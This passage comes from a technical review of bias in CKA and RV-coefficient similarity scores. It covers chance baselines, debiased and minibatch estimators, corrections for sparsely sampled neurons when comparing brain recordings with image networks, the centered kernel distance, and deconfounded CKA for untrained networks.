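|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Keeping the baseline below 0.05 takes about 19 inputs per effective dimension. A layer of 4,096 units with equal variances requires about 78,000 inputs, but 760 are enough if the effective dimension is 40.

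Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and its variance is 100 in ten directions and 0.1 in the other 990. Its effective dimension is 12. Two unrelated layers of this kind, compared on 1,000 inputs, have an expected CKA of 0.012, whereas a calculation from the width alone would give 0.5.

Activations in trained networks are often more like this example than like noise. Kornblith and colleagues examined the last hidden layer of image networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 64 units. In that layer, networks trained from different seeds shared only about ten directions, the same as the number of classes in the dataset. Even if all 64 directions had equal variance, the chance baseline on the 10,000 test images would be 0.006, so chance cannot explain a high CKA there. Chance is harder to rule out in the first convolutional layers, because noise with their 16,384 units would score 0.62 on the test images.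 Their real baseline is probably much lower, but confirming that requires measuring their effective dimension.

Gröger and colleagues describe the chance level of CKA as proportional to d/n. They derive this for units of equal variance, and it works as an approximation when d is small compared with n. It is a poor guide to trained networks, because two layers of the same width can have very different baselines, even within one model. These differences make it harder to calibrate the maximum CKA across layers.

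Preprocessing can raise the baseline CKA by evening out the variance across directions. Dividing every unit by its standard deviation usually does this. Whitening makes the variance equal in all directions, which raises the baseline as far as the width and the number of inputs allow.

Replacing dot products with another measure of similarity can also raise the baseline. Some researchers use CKA with a Gaussian similarity, exp(−distance²/2σ²), and set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. At a fraction of 0.2, two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of 0.000004. Nearly all off-diagonal entries in the table of similarities are then close to zero, the effective dimension approaches n − 1, and the baseline approaches 1 for layers of any width. In the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, this version of CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time at a fraction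 of 0.8 but only 80.6% at 0.2, perhaps partly because the baseline rose.

### The RV coefficient

Statisticians knew about this bias long before anyone compared neural networks with CKA. Yves Escoufier introduced the same quantity in the early 1970s as the RV coefficient, a generalisation of the squared correlation to groups of variables. It became a standard tool in ecology and food science, where researchers use it, for example, to compare tasters' descriptions of wines with chemical measurements of the same wines.

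*Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) traces the later work. Kazi-Aoual and colleagues published the exact mean under shuffling in 1995, in the form given above. Josse, Pagès and Husson (2008) concluded that the coefficient's value alone cannot show whether two groups of variables are related, so a test is necessary. The available large-sample tests were accurate only above about 300 observations, and shuffling was slow, so Josse and colleagues looked for smooth curves that approximate the permutation null.

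Genomics made the problem hard to ignore, because a typical study measures thousands of genes in a few dozen samples. According to *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations*, Smilde and colleagues noticed the problem in a study of gene activity in which the RV coefficient came out high in almost every comparison. In response, Smilde, Kiers and colleagues, in *Matrix correlations for high-dimensional data* (2009), worked out the score of two random matrices:

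RV ≈ pq / √((p² + (n + 1)p)(q² + (n + 1)q))

This is the noise formula given at the start, except that n + 1 replaces n because there is no centring. They traced the excess to the diagonal and proposed the modified RV coefficient, which sets the diagonal of both tables to zero. In a simulation, they gradually raised the correlation between two initially unrelated datasets, each with 20 observations and 100 variables. The modified coefficient rose from about 0 to 1, while the ordinary one rose only from 0.85 to 0.99.

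Mayer and colleagues found in 2011 that the modified coefficient still has a small bias. Centring the columns makes each row of the similarity table sum to zero. Since the diagonal entries are positive, the off-diagonal entries must be slightly negative on average. This happens in both similarity tables, so the products of matching entries tend to be positive even when the data are unrelated. With 20 observations and 100 variables per data table, unrelated data would have a modified coefficient of about 0.2 after centring. Mayer and colleagues instead replaced every r² in the formula with 1 − (1 − r²)(n − 1)/(n − 2), which averages zero for unrelated columns.

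Machine learning arrived at the statistic separately, through kernel methods. HSIC dates from 2005, and Josse and Holmes observe that the papers on it overlooked the RV coefficient, though the two have much in common. Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA for neural networks in 2019 and noted that the linear version equals the RV coefficient. Murphy and colleagues report that an updated version of that paper added a bias correction, but that researchers continued to publish uncorrected scores. In later bioinformatics work, *Another look at matrix correlations* (2019) removes the bias by splitting each data matrix into three parts.

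### Debiased CKA

A full correction has to remove both the diagonal and the bias that centring introduces. Song and colleagues developed an estimator of HSIC that does this. For four different inputs a, b, c and d, it can be described as taking the difference between network X's activations for a and b, and the dot product of that difference with the one for c and d. The same calculation is done in network Y, and the two results are multiplied together and divided by 4. The estimate is the average of this quantity over all choices of four different inputs. No input's activations are multiplied by themselves, and the mean does not have to be estimated because it cancels in each difference.

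Averaging over all sets of four inputs would be slow, but a shortcut gives the same number. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero. Write Kᵢ and Lᵢ for the sums of their i-th rows, and K₊ and L₊ for the sums of all their entries. Then

HSIC_u(X, Y) = [ Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + K₊L₊ / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ KᵢLᵢ / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The unbiased estimator of HSIC needs at least four inputs. Its average over random samples equals the population value of HSIC, whether or not the networks are related. Debiased CKA, or CKA_u, replaces ordinary HSIC with this estimator in all three terms of the CKA ratio.

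Setting the diagonal to zero works for any measure of similarity between inputs. Murphy and colleagues preferred debiased CKA to the modified RV coefficient because the latter covers only dot products.

Shi and colleagues prove that debiased CKA on n inputs has a mean of exactly 0 and a variance of exactly 2/(n(n − 3)) under shuffling. The variance does not depend on the widths or effective dimensions of the representations. The standard deviation is about 1.4/n, which gives 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs, 0.007 for 200 and 0.08 for 20. With four inputs it is 0.71, so almost any score could arise by chance. The shape of the distribution does depend on the data. When there are few effective dimensions, large positive scores are more common than under a normal distribution. Unlike a cutoff at two standard deviations, a permutation test accounts for this.

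Plug-in and debiased scores have a simple relation when all inputs lie equally far from the mean. If c is the chance baseline and both layers have the same effective dimension, then

CKA_u = (CKA − c) / (1 − c)

If two layers have a plug-in score of 0.96 on 200 inputs and the chance baseline is 0.953, their debiased score is only 0.14. That is still 20 standard deviations above zero, so the layers are related, but far less closely than 0.96 suggests. For real activations, this relation between the plug-in and debiased scores is approximate, because some inputs lie further from the mean than others.

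A permutation test that uses plug-in CKA is valid despite the bias, because the shuffled scores are inflated in the same way as the observed one. The bias is a problem when someone reads the plug-in score as an amount of similarity or compares scores whose baselines differ.

### Large input sets in small batches

A table of dot products for 10,000 inputs has 100 million entries, and comparing all layers of two deep networks requires one such table for every layer. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues avoided tables of this size with minibatch CKA. Armenta (2026) notes in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that this method uses the estimator of Song and colleagues. Minibatch CKA splits the inputs into batches, computes the three HSIC terms within each batch, averages each term over the batches, and then forms the ratio from the averages. With 40 batches of 250 inputs, each layer needs 2.5 million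 entries instead of 100 million.

Averaging CKA over minibatches requires the unbiased estimator of HSIC. Two unrelated noise layers of 1,024 units have a plug-in CKA of 0.09 on 10,000 inputs, but 0.80 on a batch of 250. Averaging over 40 such batches would still give 0.80, because every batch has the same bias. Unbiased HSIC has the same expected value on a batch of 250 as on the full set, so averaging it over batches brings the estimate closer to the true value.

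Taking the ratio last also matters, because a ratio calculated within a small batch has a noisy denominator. Minibatch CKA loses some precision because it leaves out pairs of inputs from different batches. For unrelated layers in this example, its standard deviation is about 0.0009, compared with 0.00014 for debiased CKA on all inputs at once.

### Why some bias always remains

Each of the three HSIC estimates in debiased CKA is unbiased, but their ratio can be biased. Suppose the true numerator is 0.4 and the true denominator is 1, so CKA is 0.4. Suppose also that the numerator is estimated exactly, while the denominator is estimated as 0.5 in half of all samples and 1.5 in the other half. The denominator is then correct on average, but the estimated CKA is 0.8 in half of the samples and 0.27 in the other half, which averages 0.53. This bias disappears under shuffling because the denominator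 is the same for every shuffle, so the ratio averages zero when the numerator does.

A better formula could reduce this error but not remove it in all cases. In the proof by Xiong and colleagues, all units of one network respond to the inputs in the same way, A. Each unit sampled from the other network responds in way A with probability p and otherwise in an unrelated way, B. The population CKA is then p/√(2p² − 2p + 1). A researcher can learn about p only from the number of sampled units that respond in way A. The average of any estimator is therefore a polynomial in p, meaning a sum of whole-number powers of p with fixed coefficients. The expression for CKA is not a polynomial, so no estimator's average can equal it over any range of p.

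This proof relies on sampling the units, but a researcher can read every unit of an artificial network. The same reasoning works when only the inputs vary. Suppose half of all images show outdoor scenes, a share p of all images show dogs, and every dog is outdoors. One network has a single unit that is active for outdoor scenes, and the other has a single unit that is active for dogs. Their CKA is the squared correlation between the two units, which equals p/(1 − p). A random image shows a dog outdoors with probability p, another outdoor scene with probability ½ − p, or an indoor scene with probability ½. The probability of any particular sample of n images is a product of n such factors, so the average of any estimator over all samples is a polynomial in p. Since p/(1 − p) is not a polynomial, no estimator has an average equal to the CKA for every p.

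*High-dimensional inference on covariance structures via the extended cross-data-matrix methodology* (2015) gives an estimator of the population RV coefficient that is biased at every sample size n but converges to the true value. Under the paper's assumptions, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even when the data have many more features than samples. The remaining bias of debiased CKA also vanishes as the number of inputs grows, provided that the complete set of units is used. If the units are only a sample of a brain's neurons, the estimate is too low, and adding inputs does not correct this.

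### Scores below zero

Population HSIC is a sum of squared covariances, so population CKA cannot be negative. A negative debiased score on a random sample of inputs therefore comes from sampling error. For unrelated networks, about half or more of the scores should be negative. A negative score does not indicate opposite representations, because reversing the sign of every unit leaves CKA unchanged.

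Replacing negative scores with zero before averaging brings back part of the bias. If the scores for unrelated networks are roughly normally distributed, their average rises to 0.4 standard deviations. This is 0.03 for 20 inputs and 0.003 for 200, where it hardly matters.

A debiased CKA score many standard deviations below zero usually results from the choice of inputs. For example, suppose 900 images show each of 30 objects against each of 30 backgrounds. One network represents only the object, with all objects equally distinct, and the other represents only the background in the same way. Because the design is balanced, every covariance between the two networks is exactly zero, and so is plug-in CKA. Pairing the images at random would produce some covariance by chance, with an average plug-in CKA of 1/31. Debiased CKA corrects for this chance covariance even though the balanced design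 rules it out, so the score comes to −1/30, which is 21 standard deviations below zero.

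## Brain recordings compared with image networks

Studies that compare brain recordings with an image network often use too few images and record too few neurons. These two shortages bias plug-in CKA in opposite directions, and debiasing corrects only for the shortage of images.

Both errors are relevant to a well-known claim about vision. In primates, visual signals pass from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects. Since 2014, several groups have reported that V1 most resembles the early layers of image networks and IT the late ones.

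### Too few images: the THINGS experiment

Murphy and colleagues used THINGS, a public collection of brain responses to photographs of objects. Some responses were recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, and others with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Murphy and colleagues used data from three participants for each method and one image per object class, which gave 720 images for fMRI and 1,854 for MEG.

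The study compared these recordings with two networks trained to classify photographs. ResNet18 is a standard design with 18 layers. CORnet-S has blocks that correspond to the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT, and it had the highest score in its family on Brain-Score, a benchmark of similarity to the brain. The study repeated each comparison with the rows of the recordings shuffled, and again with a same-sized table of normally distributed random numbers.

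| Brain data | Plug-in CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, real order | slightly above the shuffled version | small but positive |
| MEG, real order | same as the shuffled version | about zero |
| Shuffled rows | rises from layer to layer | about zero |
| Random numbers | high | about zero |

Judged by the plug-in scores alone, both networks would have seemed to resemble both kinds of recording, more so in later layers. The chance baseline, measured by the average shuffled score, explains the rise. The images and the brain data are the same for every layer, so this baseline can rise only because later layers have more effective dimensions.

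The size of a brain region has a similar effect. V1 has 997 voxels on average in these participants, and the left fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, has 112. A table of random numbers the size of V1's would score about twice as high as one the size of the face area's, whichever network layer they were compared with. In MEG, the researcher chooses the number of columns. Murphy and colleagues used 39 sensors at the back of the head and 200 readings per second, so a single time point gives 39 columns and half a second gives 3,900. For random data, using the longer window would raise the plug-in score nearly sixfold.

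Murphy and colleagues also drew random numbers with the mean and standard deviation of each real voxel. These scored the same as plain noise, while shuffled recordings behaved differently. They suggest that plug-in CKA responds partly to a general structure shared by all fMRI data. A simpler explanation is that real voxels correlate with one another, so their variance lies in fewer directions than that of independent noise. This lower effective dimension lowers the chance baseline. The random numbers lacked these correlations because they matched only each voxel's mean and standard deviation.

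#### The effect that survived

For fMRI, debiased CKA recovered the expected order, in which early visual areas matched early layers best and later areas matched later ones. The difference between the plug-in scores on the original and shuffled data was roughly equal to the debiased score. When Murphy and colleagues then shuffled a growing share of the images, the similarity between V1 and the first layers of ResNet18 declined gradually. Debiased CKA had found no similarity between those layers and the left parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes, and shuffling did not change this.

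A small debiased score can still be strong evidence of a relation. When 720 images are shuffled, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.002, so a score of 0.01 would be five standard deviations above chance. Five shuffles per participant are enough to estimate the average chance score but too few for a permutation test, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/6.

The absence of an MEG effect is weaker evidence because Murphy and colleagues used a single way of cleaning the signal, and they expect that less noisy data would make a relation easier to detect. They also suggest that the limited number of images may explain the small fMRI scores. Measurement noise is a more likely cause, since debiasing already removes most of the error from having few images, on average. Noise increases each voxel's variance, and therefore the denominator of CKA, but not the voxel's covariance with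 the network.

More images were available, since the fMRI participants had seen 12 from each class, or 8,640 in all. Using all of them could have lowered the chance baseline by a factor of up to 12, provided the effective dimensions stayed about the same.

Murphy and colleagues note that CKA is also used as a training target. In 2023, Dapello and colleagues trained networks to increase their CKA with recordings from monkey IT, without specifying a bias correction. A network can raise its plug-in CKA score by spreading its variance over more directions. They also found that the trained networks agreed better with human behaviour and resisted adversarial images better. An inflated similarity score cannot explain those gains, but it is unclear whether greater similarity to the brain produced them.

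### Why recording fewer neurons lowers the score

In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) calculated how much similarity is lost when d neurons are used to represent a large population. Their result follows from counting pairs of neurons. Suppose every neuron has variance 1, the number of images is unlimited, and HSIC is an average over pairs of neurons instead of a sum.

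HSIC(X, X) is then the average squared correlation between two neurons of the same brain region. For two different neurons drawn at random, this average is 1/ν, where ν is the effective dimension of the full population. For a neuron paired with itself, the squared correlation is 1. Self-pairs are a negligible share of all pairs in a large population, but they are a share 1/d of the pairs in the recording. The recorded average is therefore

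(1/d) · 1 + (1 − 1/d) · (1/ν) = (1/ν) · (1 + (ν − 1)/d)

The numerator of CKA pairs neurons with units of the model, so it contains no self-pairs and is correct on average. Only the denominator is too large. If the researcher reads every unit of the model, the measured score is approximately

measured CKA ≈ true CKA / √(1 + (ν − 1)/d)

When both sides are samples of neurons, as in a comparison of two monkeys, the score is divided by two such square roots, one for each side. The next table shows the share of the true CKA that remains when only the brain side is a sample.

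| Recorded neurons | Effective dimension 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Debiased CKA does not remove this error, because it leaves out only the comparisons of an image with itself. Murphy and colleagues presented it as a way to compare brain regions of different sizes. Chun and colleagues object that this works only when the true similarity is zero. Random matrices score zero at every width, but the score for two related representations still depends on the number of recorded neurons.

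The objection applies less directly to fMRI. A scanner records every voxel in a region, so no data are missing if the question is about the pattern of voxels. If the question is about neurons, the formula does not fit either, because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons instead of sampling them at random.

The order of the layers also stays the same, because for a given brain recording the square root lowers the scores of every layer and every fully read network by the same proportion. Murphy and colleagues' finding that V1 is closest to early layers therefore does not depend on the number of voxels, but a comparison between the scores of V1 and the fusiform face area might depend on it.

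### How directions get lost

Kang and colleagues explain the same loss through the eigenvectors of the table of dot products between all n images in one representation. Each eigenvector gives every image a number, for instance high for animals and low for tools, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the variance follows that pattern. Mᵢⱼ is the squared dot product, or overlap, between the i-th eigenvector for the brain and the j-th for the model. It equals the squared correlation rᵢⱼ² in the formula behind the chance baseline, so CKA is a sum of these overlaps, each weighted by its two eigenvalues. Overlaps between the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore count most.

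A recording of d neurons does not give the eigenvectors of the whole population. Each sample eigenvector is a mixture of several population eigenvectors, and the mixture grows broader as d falls. Kang and colleagues call this delocalization. If a table Q holds the average squared overlap of each sample eigenvector with each population eigenvector, and the model is fully read, the expected overlaps between the recording and the model are

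M = Q · M*

where M* holds the overlaps for the full population. When Q is close to the identity matrix, the recording shows the true overlaps. When its rows are spread out, a strong match between one brain direction and one model direction appears as many weak matches.

A direction can also disappear altogether. In the standard example, one population eigenvalue has size ℓ and all the others equal 1. For large n and d, the sample reveals the special direction only if

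ℓ > 1 + √(n/d)

With 200 images and 50 neurons, the threshold is 3. An eigenvalue of 5 exceeds it, but the top sample eigenvector has a squared overlap of only about 0.38 with the true one. With 200 neurons, the squared overlap rises to 0.75. Below the threshold, the sample eigenvector points in an almost random direction, and its squared overlap with the true one is of order 1/n. The same kind of transition hides a weak canonical correlation in noise.

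Kang and colleagues checked the theory on a trained ResNet18, where they knew the full population of units. They recorded a layer's responses to CIFAR-10 images and sampled random mixtures of its units rather than single units. The measured drift of the eigenvectors matched the prediction. CKA between a sample and the full layer would be 1 without sampling error, but it was far below 1 when the sample was small.

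The explanation based on eigenvectors agrees with the one based on counting self-pairs. As the sample eigenvectors deviate from the population eigenvectors, the sample eigenvalues become more spread out. These two effects cancel on average in the numerator of CKA, but the denominator contains only eigenvalues, so their greater spread is not offset there.

### Estimating the overlaps of the full population

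Kang and colleagues also propose a method for working back from the recording to the population:

1. Assume that the population eigenvalues follow a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−1−δ), and find the δ that best explains the eigenvalues of the recording.
2. Calculate Q from these eigenvalues, the number of images and the number of neurons.
3. Find the table M* with entries between 0 and 1 for which Q · M* comes closest to the measured overlaps.

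The first step has to assume that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, because a recording with fewer neurons than images has many eigenvalues of zero, which contain no information about how the population's eigenvalues decline. Kang and colleagues base this assumption on earlier measurements in visual cortex. A region in which several groups of neurons have different spectra could violate it, and they suggest a power law with a break as a possible extension.

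Q has no stable inverse unless neurons greatly outnumber images, so the third step can recover overlaps only for the leading directions. This is often enough for CKA. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−1.2), for example, the first three directions contribute about 91% of the score of two identical representations. Recording more neurons makes more directions recoverable, whereas adding images has little effect on the leading ones.

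In simulations with two identical populations, the method inferred a similarity close to 1 from about 20 neurons, while the raw scores were much lower. Kang and colleagues then constructed a case in which sampling reverses a ranking. One model shared the simulated brain's first three eigenvectors, and a second model shared the next three. The second model was more similar to the full population, as measured by SVCCA with ten directions on each side. With 200 images and 30 neurons, the first model scored higher, because the directions that the second model shared with the brain had smaller eigenvalues and changed more under sampling.

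This reversal depends on the measure. SVCCA gives the ten directions equal weight, so a model's score falls more when it matches the brain on the weaker ones. With CKA, a small sample of neurons lowers the scores by the same proportion on average for all models whose units are all read. Chance variation between samples can still reorder models with similar scores.

For a test on real neurons, Kang and colleagues used recordings from macaque V2, the visual area after V1. They reduced 103 neurons to 20 and compared them with 32 image models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The inferred similarity was always higher than the raw score, and the two scores ranked some models differently. The correction went in the expected direction, but the true similarity between V2 and these models is unknown, so this test cannot show whether the correction was the right size.

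The method also treats the images as fixed. It estimates the plug-in CKA that all neurons would give on those same images, and that value includes chance similarity from having few images. For two unrelated representations, a perfect correction for missing neurons would raise the score to the chance baseline.

### Correcting for images and neurons together

Chun and colleagues remove both kinds of self-comparison. Write x_a for the responses of neuron a. For the denominator of CKA, they average the unbiased estimator HSIC_u over pairs of different neurons only:

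HSIC_c(X, X) = Σ_{a≠b} HSIC_u(x_a, x_b) / (d(d − 1))

If X and Y contain different neurons, the numerator is still HSIC_u(X, Y), averaged over pairs of neurons. If they contain the same neurons, as when a researcher compares two presentations of the same images, the numerator must also exclude each neuron's comparison with itself. Each of the three terms is then correct on average. Their ratio is still biased, but Chun and colleagues found this bias to be much smaller than the bias from missing neurons. Averaging each term over repeated samples before dividing reduces the remaining bias.

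The paper's simplest test compares two samples of 200 neurons each, drawn from the same population and responding to the same 200 inputs. The population's effective dimension is 300, and the true CKA is 1. The paper's formulas give 0.62 for plug-in CKA and 0.40 for debiased CKA. The corrected estimate was close to 1. Plug-in CKA is closer to the true value than debiased CKA here only because one of its errors partly offsets the other.

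#### Monkeys compared with monkeys

The recordings came from two monkeys that viewed more than 20,000 THINGS images. Electrode arrays in V1, V4 and IT provided 1,046 channels in one animal and 960 in the other, each measuring the average spiking activity near one electrode. Chun and colleagues first divided the electrodes of one region in one animal into two random groups. Because both groups sample the same population, their true CKA is 1, so this test has a known answer, unlike the V2 test. With 2,000 images, the corrected score stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. Plug-in and debiased CKA were far too low and depended strongly on the number of electrodes.

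Between the two animals, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. The correction assumes that the electrodes are a random sample of the region, but an array records only the neurons near it. If the arrays in two monkeys cover different parts of the visual field, their V1 responses will differ even if the two V1 areas work alike. It is therefore safer to apply these values to the recorded patches than to the whole regions.

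#### Networks compared with monkeys

Chun and colleagues then compared ResNet18 and CORnet-S with each region, using 1,000 images. With all three estimators, V1 was most similar to early layers and IT to late ones. The corrected similarity to the best layer was lower for IT than for V1, but the two monkeys' recordings were also less similar to each other in IT. Relative to the similarity between animals, the networks were about equally close to all three regions, so the lower score for IT does not necessarily mean that the networks model IT less well.

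This comparison provides a known reference pair, which a CKA score alone does not, but it depends on correcting for the limited number of neurons sampled. The three estimators gave similar results for V1. For V4 and IT, plug-in and debiased CKA had not levelled off even when Chun and colleagues used every available electrode. Without the correction, the scores would therefore have mixed real differences between the regions with differences in how well the electrodes sampled them.

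The correction also changed a conclusion about object categories. To measure how well a region separates two categories, Chun and colleagues calculated the CKA between the same neurons' responses to images of each category. A low score would mean that the region represents the two categories differently. In this comparison the neurons are the rows and the images are the columns, so using too few images makes the score too low. Debiased CKA suggested that V1 represents categories differently, but the corrected score was close to 1 for every pair. In IT, natural objects were more distinct from one another than in V1, while pairs of artificial objects still scored near 1.

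### A distance that can be estimated without bias

Because CKA is a ratio, no correction removes its bias in every case. Xiong and colleagues therefore study the centered kernel distance (CKD), which combines the same three terms without dividing:

CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 · HSIC(X, Y)

The squared distance is zero when the two systems have the same table of similarities between inputs, and it grows as the tables diverge. The estimator of Chun and colleagues, which leaves out repeated images and repeated neurons, gives the first two terms, and the ordinary unbiased HSIC gives the third. Because each term's estimate is unbiased, the estimated squared distance is correct on average with at least two neurons and four images.

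They also prove a limit on how far the estimate varies. With n images and d_X and d_Y sampled neurons, let ε = 1/n + 1/d_X + 1/d_Y. Then

variance ≤ C · (CKD² · ε + ε²)

where C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. Since there is no bias, the variance is the whole mean squared error. For two different systems, the bound falls roughly in proportion to ε, and for identical systems it falls in proportion to ε².

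With 1,000 images and 50 neurons from each of two animals, the bound's ε is 0.041. Doubling the number of images reduces it only to 0.0405, while doubling the number of neurons reduces it to 0.021. Xiong and colleagues recommend using about as many images as neurons, unless one is much harder to increase.

#### What independence from dimension means

Natural images vary along many dimensions, which makes many quantities impractical to estimate. To learn how one neuron responds to every possible input, a researcher may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the input dimension. In a typical case with ten dimensions, halving the mean squared error takes 64 times as many inputs. The input dimension could affect the bound for CKD only through C, which bounded firing rates limit in any number of dimensions.

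This guarantee concerns the absolute error, but the distance itself can become small when responses have many effective dimensions. For neurons with variance 1, HSIC(X, X) equals 1/ν, so two unrelated populations with ν = 100 have a squared distance of 0.02. An error of 0.01 would be half of that. The theorem is therefore compatible with Chun and colleagues' finding that responses with more effective dimensions require more neurons, because that finding concerns the proportion of similarity lost.

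#### Tests of the error bound

Xiong and colleagues first used random networks with one hidden layer, for which they could calculate the true distance. They varied the input dimension from 10 to 1,000 and found variances consistent with the bound. The estimates were sometimes more precise in higher dimensions because the two networks were closer together.

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet were compared on ImageNet photographs and on images of objects on white backgrounds, which the networks had not seen. The variance declined in a similar way for both. It also declined similarly for recordings from V1, V4 and IT in two monkeys, which covered 22,248 images shown once each. In all these tests, increasing only the number of images or only the number of neurons eventually stopped reducing the variance.

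In a final test, Xiong and colleagues placed six monkey recordings and four networks on one map according to the distances between them. A sample of 100 images and 100 neurons gave a more reliable map than samples with more images but fewer neurons. Small samples also reproduced the full-data ranking of distances better with CKD than with CKA. The researchers attribute this to CKA's denominator, which also has to be estimated. CKD was therefore more repeatable on these data, though this does not establish that its ranking is more meaningful.

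CKD depends on the scale of the responses, but spiking activity and network activations have no common unit. Rescaling both sides so that HSIC(X, X) and HSIC(Y, Y) equal 1 would make the squared distance 2 − 2 · CKA, which would bring back the bias of the ratio. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on scale as a limitation and do not propose CKD as a general replacement for other measures.

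Noise that varies between presentations does not bias the estimator if it is independent across neurons, even with a single presentation per image. However, neurons often fluctuate together, and the estimator then counts part of this shared noise as a response to the image. Two presentations per image are enough to remove this error if each neuron's response in the first is paired only with other neurons' responses in the second.

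### What a permutation baseline leaves uncorrected

Earlier work, including that of Gröger and colleagues, dealt with inflated scores by finding an empirical zero point. Xiong and colleagues agree that this has curbed overconfident claims of similarity, but object that it does not correct biased sampling of images or neurons. They consider this a particular problem in neuroscience, where images and neurons are both scarce.

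In the example with an effective dimension of 300, two samples from the same population had a plug-in CKA of 0.62. Two unrelated populations of that kind would score about 0.37 with the same numbers of images and neurons. If the scores are rescaled so that 0.37 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, the two samples from the same population score about 0.4. Shuffling the images corrects the baseline for unrelated populations, but it does not reveal that missing neurons also lower the score a perfect match can reach.

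The objection applies to measurements of how similar two systems are. A permutation test of whether they are related at all remains valid with few neurons, because the shuffled tables contain the same neurons as the real ones. An estimate of CKD does not replace this test, because a distance of zero means that two systems are identical, while unrelated systems have a positive distance whose size depends on both of them.

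Xiong and colleagues' estimator removes the bias that comes from using a small random sample to represent a population. Like Chun and colleagues' estimator, it assumes that each neuron is drawn independently. If electrodes pick up mostly large or very active cells, both methods estimate the similarity of a population made up mostly of those cells.

### Which error dominates

Chun and colleagues' formula for plug-in CKA makes it possible to compare the two errors directly. Suppose that the model is fully read, that all images lie equally far from the mean and that all neurons have equal variance. If C is the true CKA, the expected score is approximately

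(C + √(ν_X · ν_Y)/n) / √((1 + ν_X/n + ν_X/d)(1 + ν_Y/n))

The term added to C in the numerator accounts for the chance similarity from having few images. The term ν_X/d in the denominator accounts for the loss from having few neurons. The table applies the formula to a brain region and a model, each with an effective dimension of 100.

| Images | Recorded neurons | Plug-in CKA if unrelated | Plug-in CKA if the true value is 0.3 | Debiased CKA if the true value is 0.3 |
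|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The plug-in score is too high when there are few images and many neurons, and debiasing corrects most of that error. Debiasing hardly changes the score when there are many images and few neurons, which leaves it too low. With few images and few neurons, a plug-in score of 0.26 is close to the true value of 0.3 by coincidence, but an unrelated pair would score 0.16.

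The direction of the error also depends on the true similarity. The score can only be too high on average for an unrelated pair, and too low for a perfectly matched one. Having too few images is therefore the main risk when claiming that two systems are alike, and having too few neurons is the main risk when claiming that they differ.

A researcher comparing two artificial networks can usually read every unit, which makes the neuron correction unnecessary. The layer is the whole population, so a unit's comparison with itself belongs in the true value of HSIC(X, X). Leaving out these self-comparisons can make the score meaningless. In a layer of ten uncorrelated units with equal variance, for example, every pair of different units has zero covariance, so the corrected denominator would be zero on average, even though the layer's CKA with itself is 1.

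The correction matters again if a researcher stores only a random subset of a layer's units to save memory, or treats a network's units as a sample from a much wider, hypothetical network.

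## Untrained networks that score as similar

Shuffled rows and debiased estimators address errors from small samples, but they do not help when two networks resemble each other for a reason unrelated to learning. If two networks with random weights receive the same photographs, nearly identical photographs produce nearly identical activations in each network, while very different photographs usually produce different ones. The activations in both networks therefore reflect the similarities among the images, so the networks score as similar before any training.

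A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of pixels, with independent, normally distributed weights. As the layer gets wider, its table of dot products approaches the table for the images themselves. For two such layers of d units each and a large number of images, CKA is approximately

d / (d + ν + 1)

where ν is the effective dimension of the images. With ν = 10, two random layers of 64 units score 0.85 and two of 1,000 units score 0.99. The number of images does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them does not lower the score. A permutation test would reject chance, and correctly so, because the two layers really are related.

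Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with an untrained one and with one that had memorised random labels. The early layers had fairly high CKA in both comparisons, even though their filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification.

### Regressing out the images

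Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) were the first to study the problem in depth, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. In their opening example, the first layers of two randomly initialized ResNets had a CKA of 0.99. A ResNet trained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although this pair should be more similar.

Their correction, deconfounded CKA, subtracts the part of each network's similarity table that the images can explain. Let K₀ be the table of dot products between the images' pixels and K the table for one layer. A regression finds the multiple of K₀ that best fits K, and only the remainder enters the comparison:

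dK = K − αK₀, with α = Σᵢⱼ(K₀)ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ(K₀)ᵢⱼ²

The subtraction can produce negative eigenvalues, which a matrix of dot products cannot have, so the method sets them to zero and rescales the rest. It then computes CKA from the two corrected matrices. In the example, the random pair's score fell from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored as more similar.

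The example is only an illustration, because it uses 20 images and plug-in CKA. With 20 images, two unrelated tables with an effective dimension of 8 have a chance baseline of 0.42, so the 0.43 that remains after the regression could be chance similarity. Shuffling the images after the regression would test this. The "random" networks were also not fully independent, because they were copies of the pretrained ResNet with a large amount of noise added to every weight.

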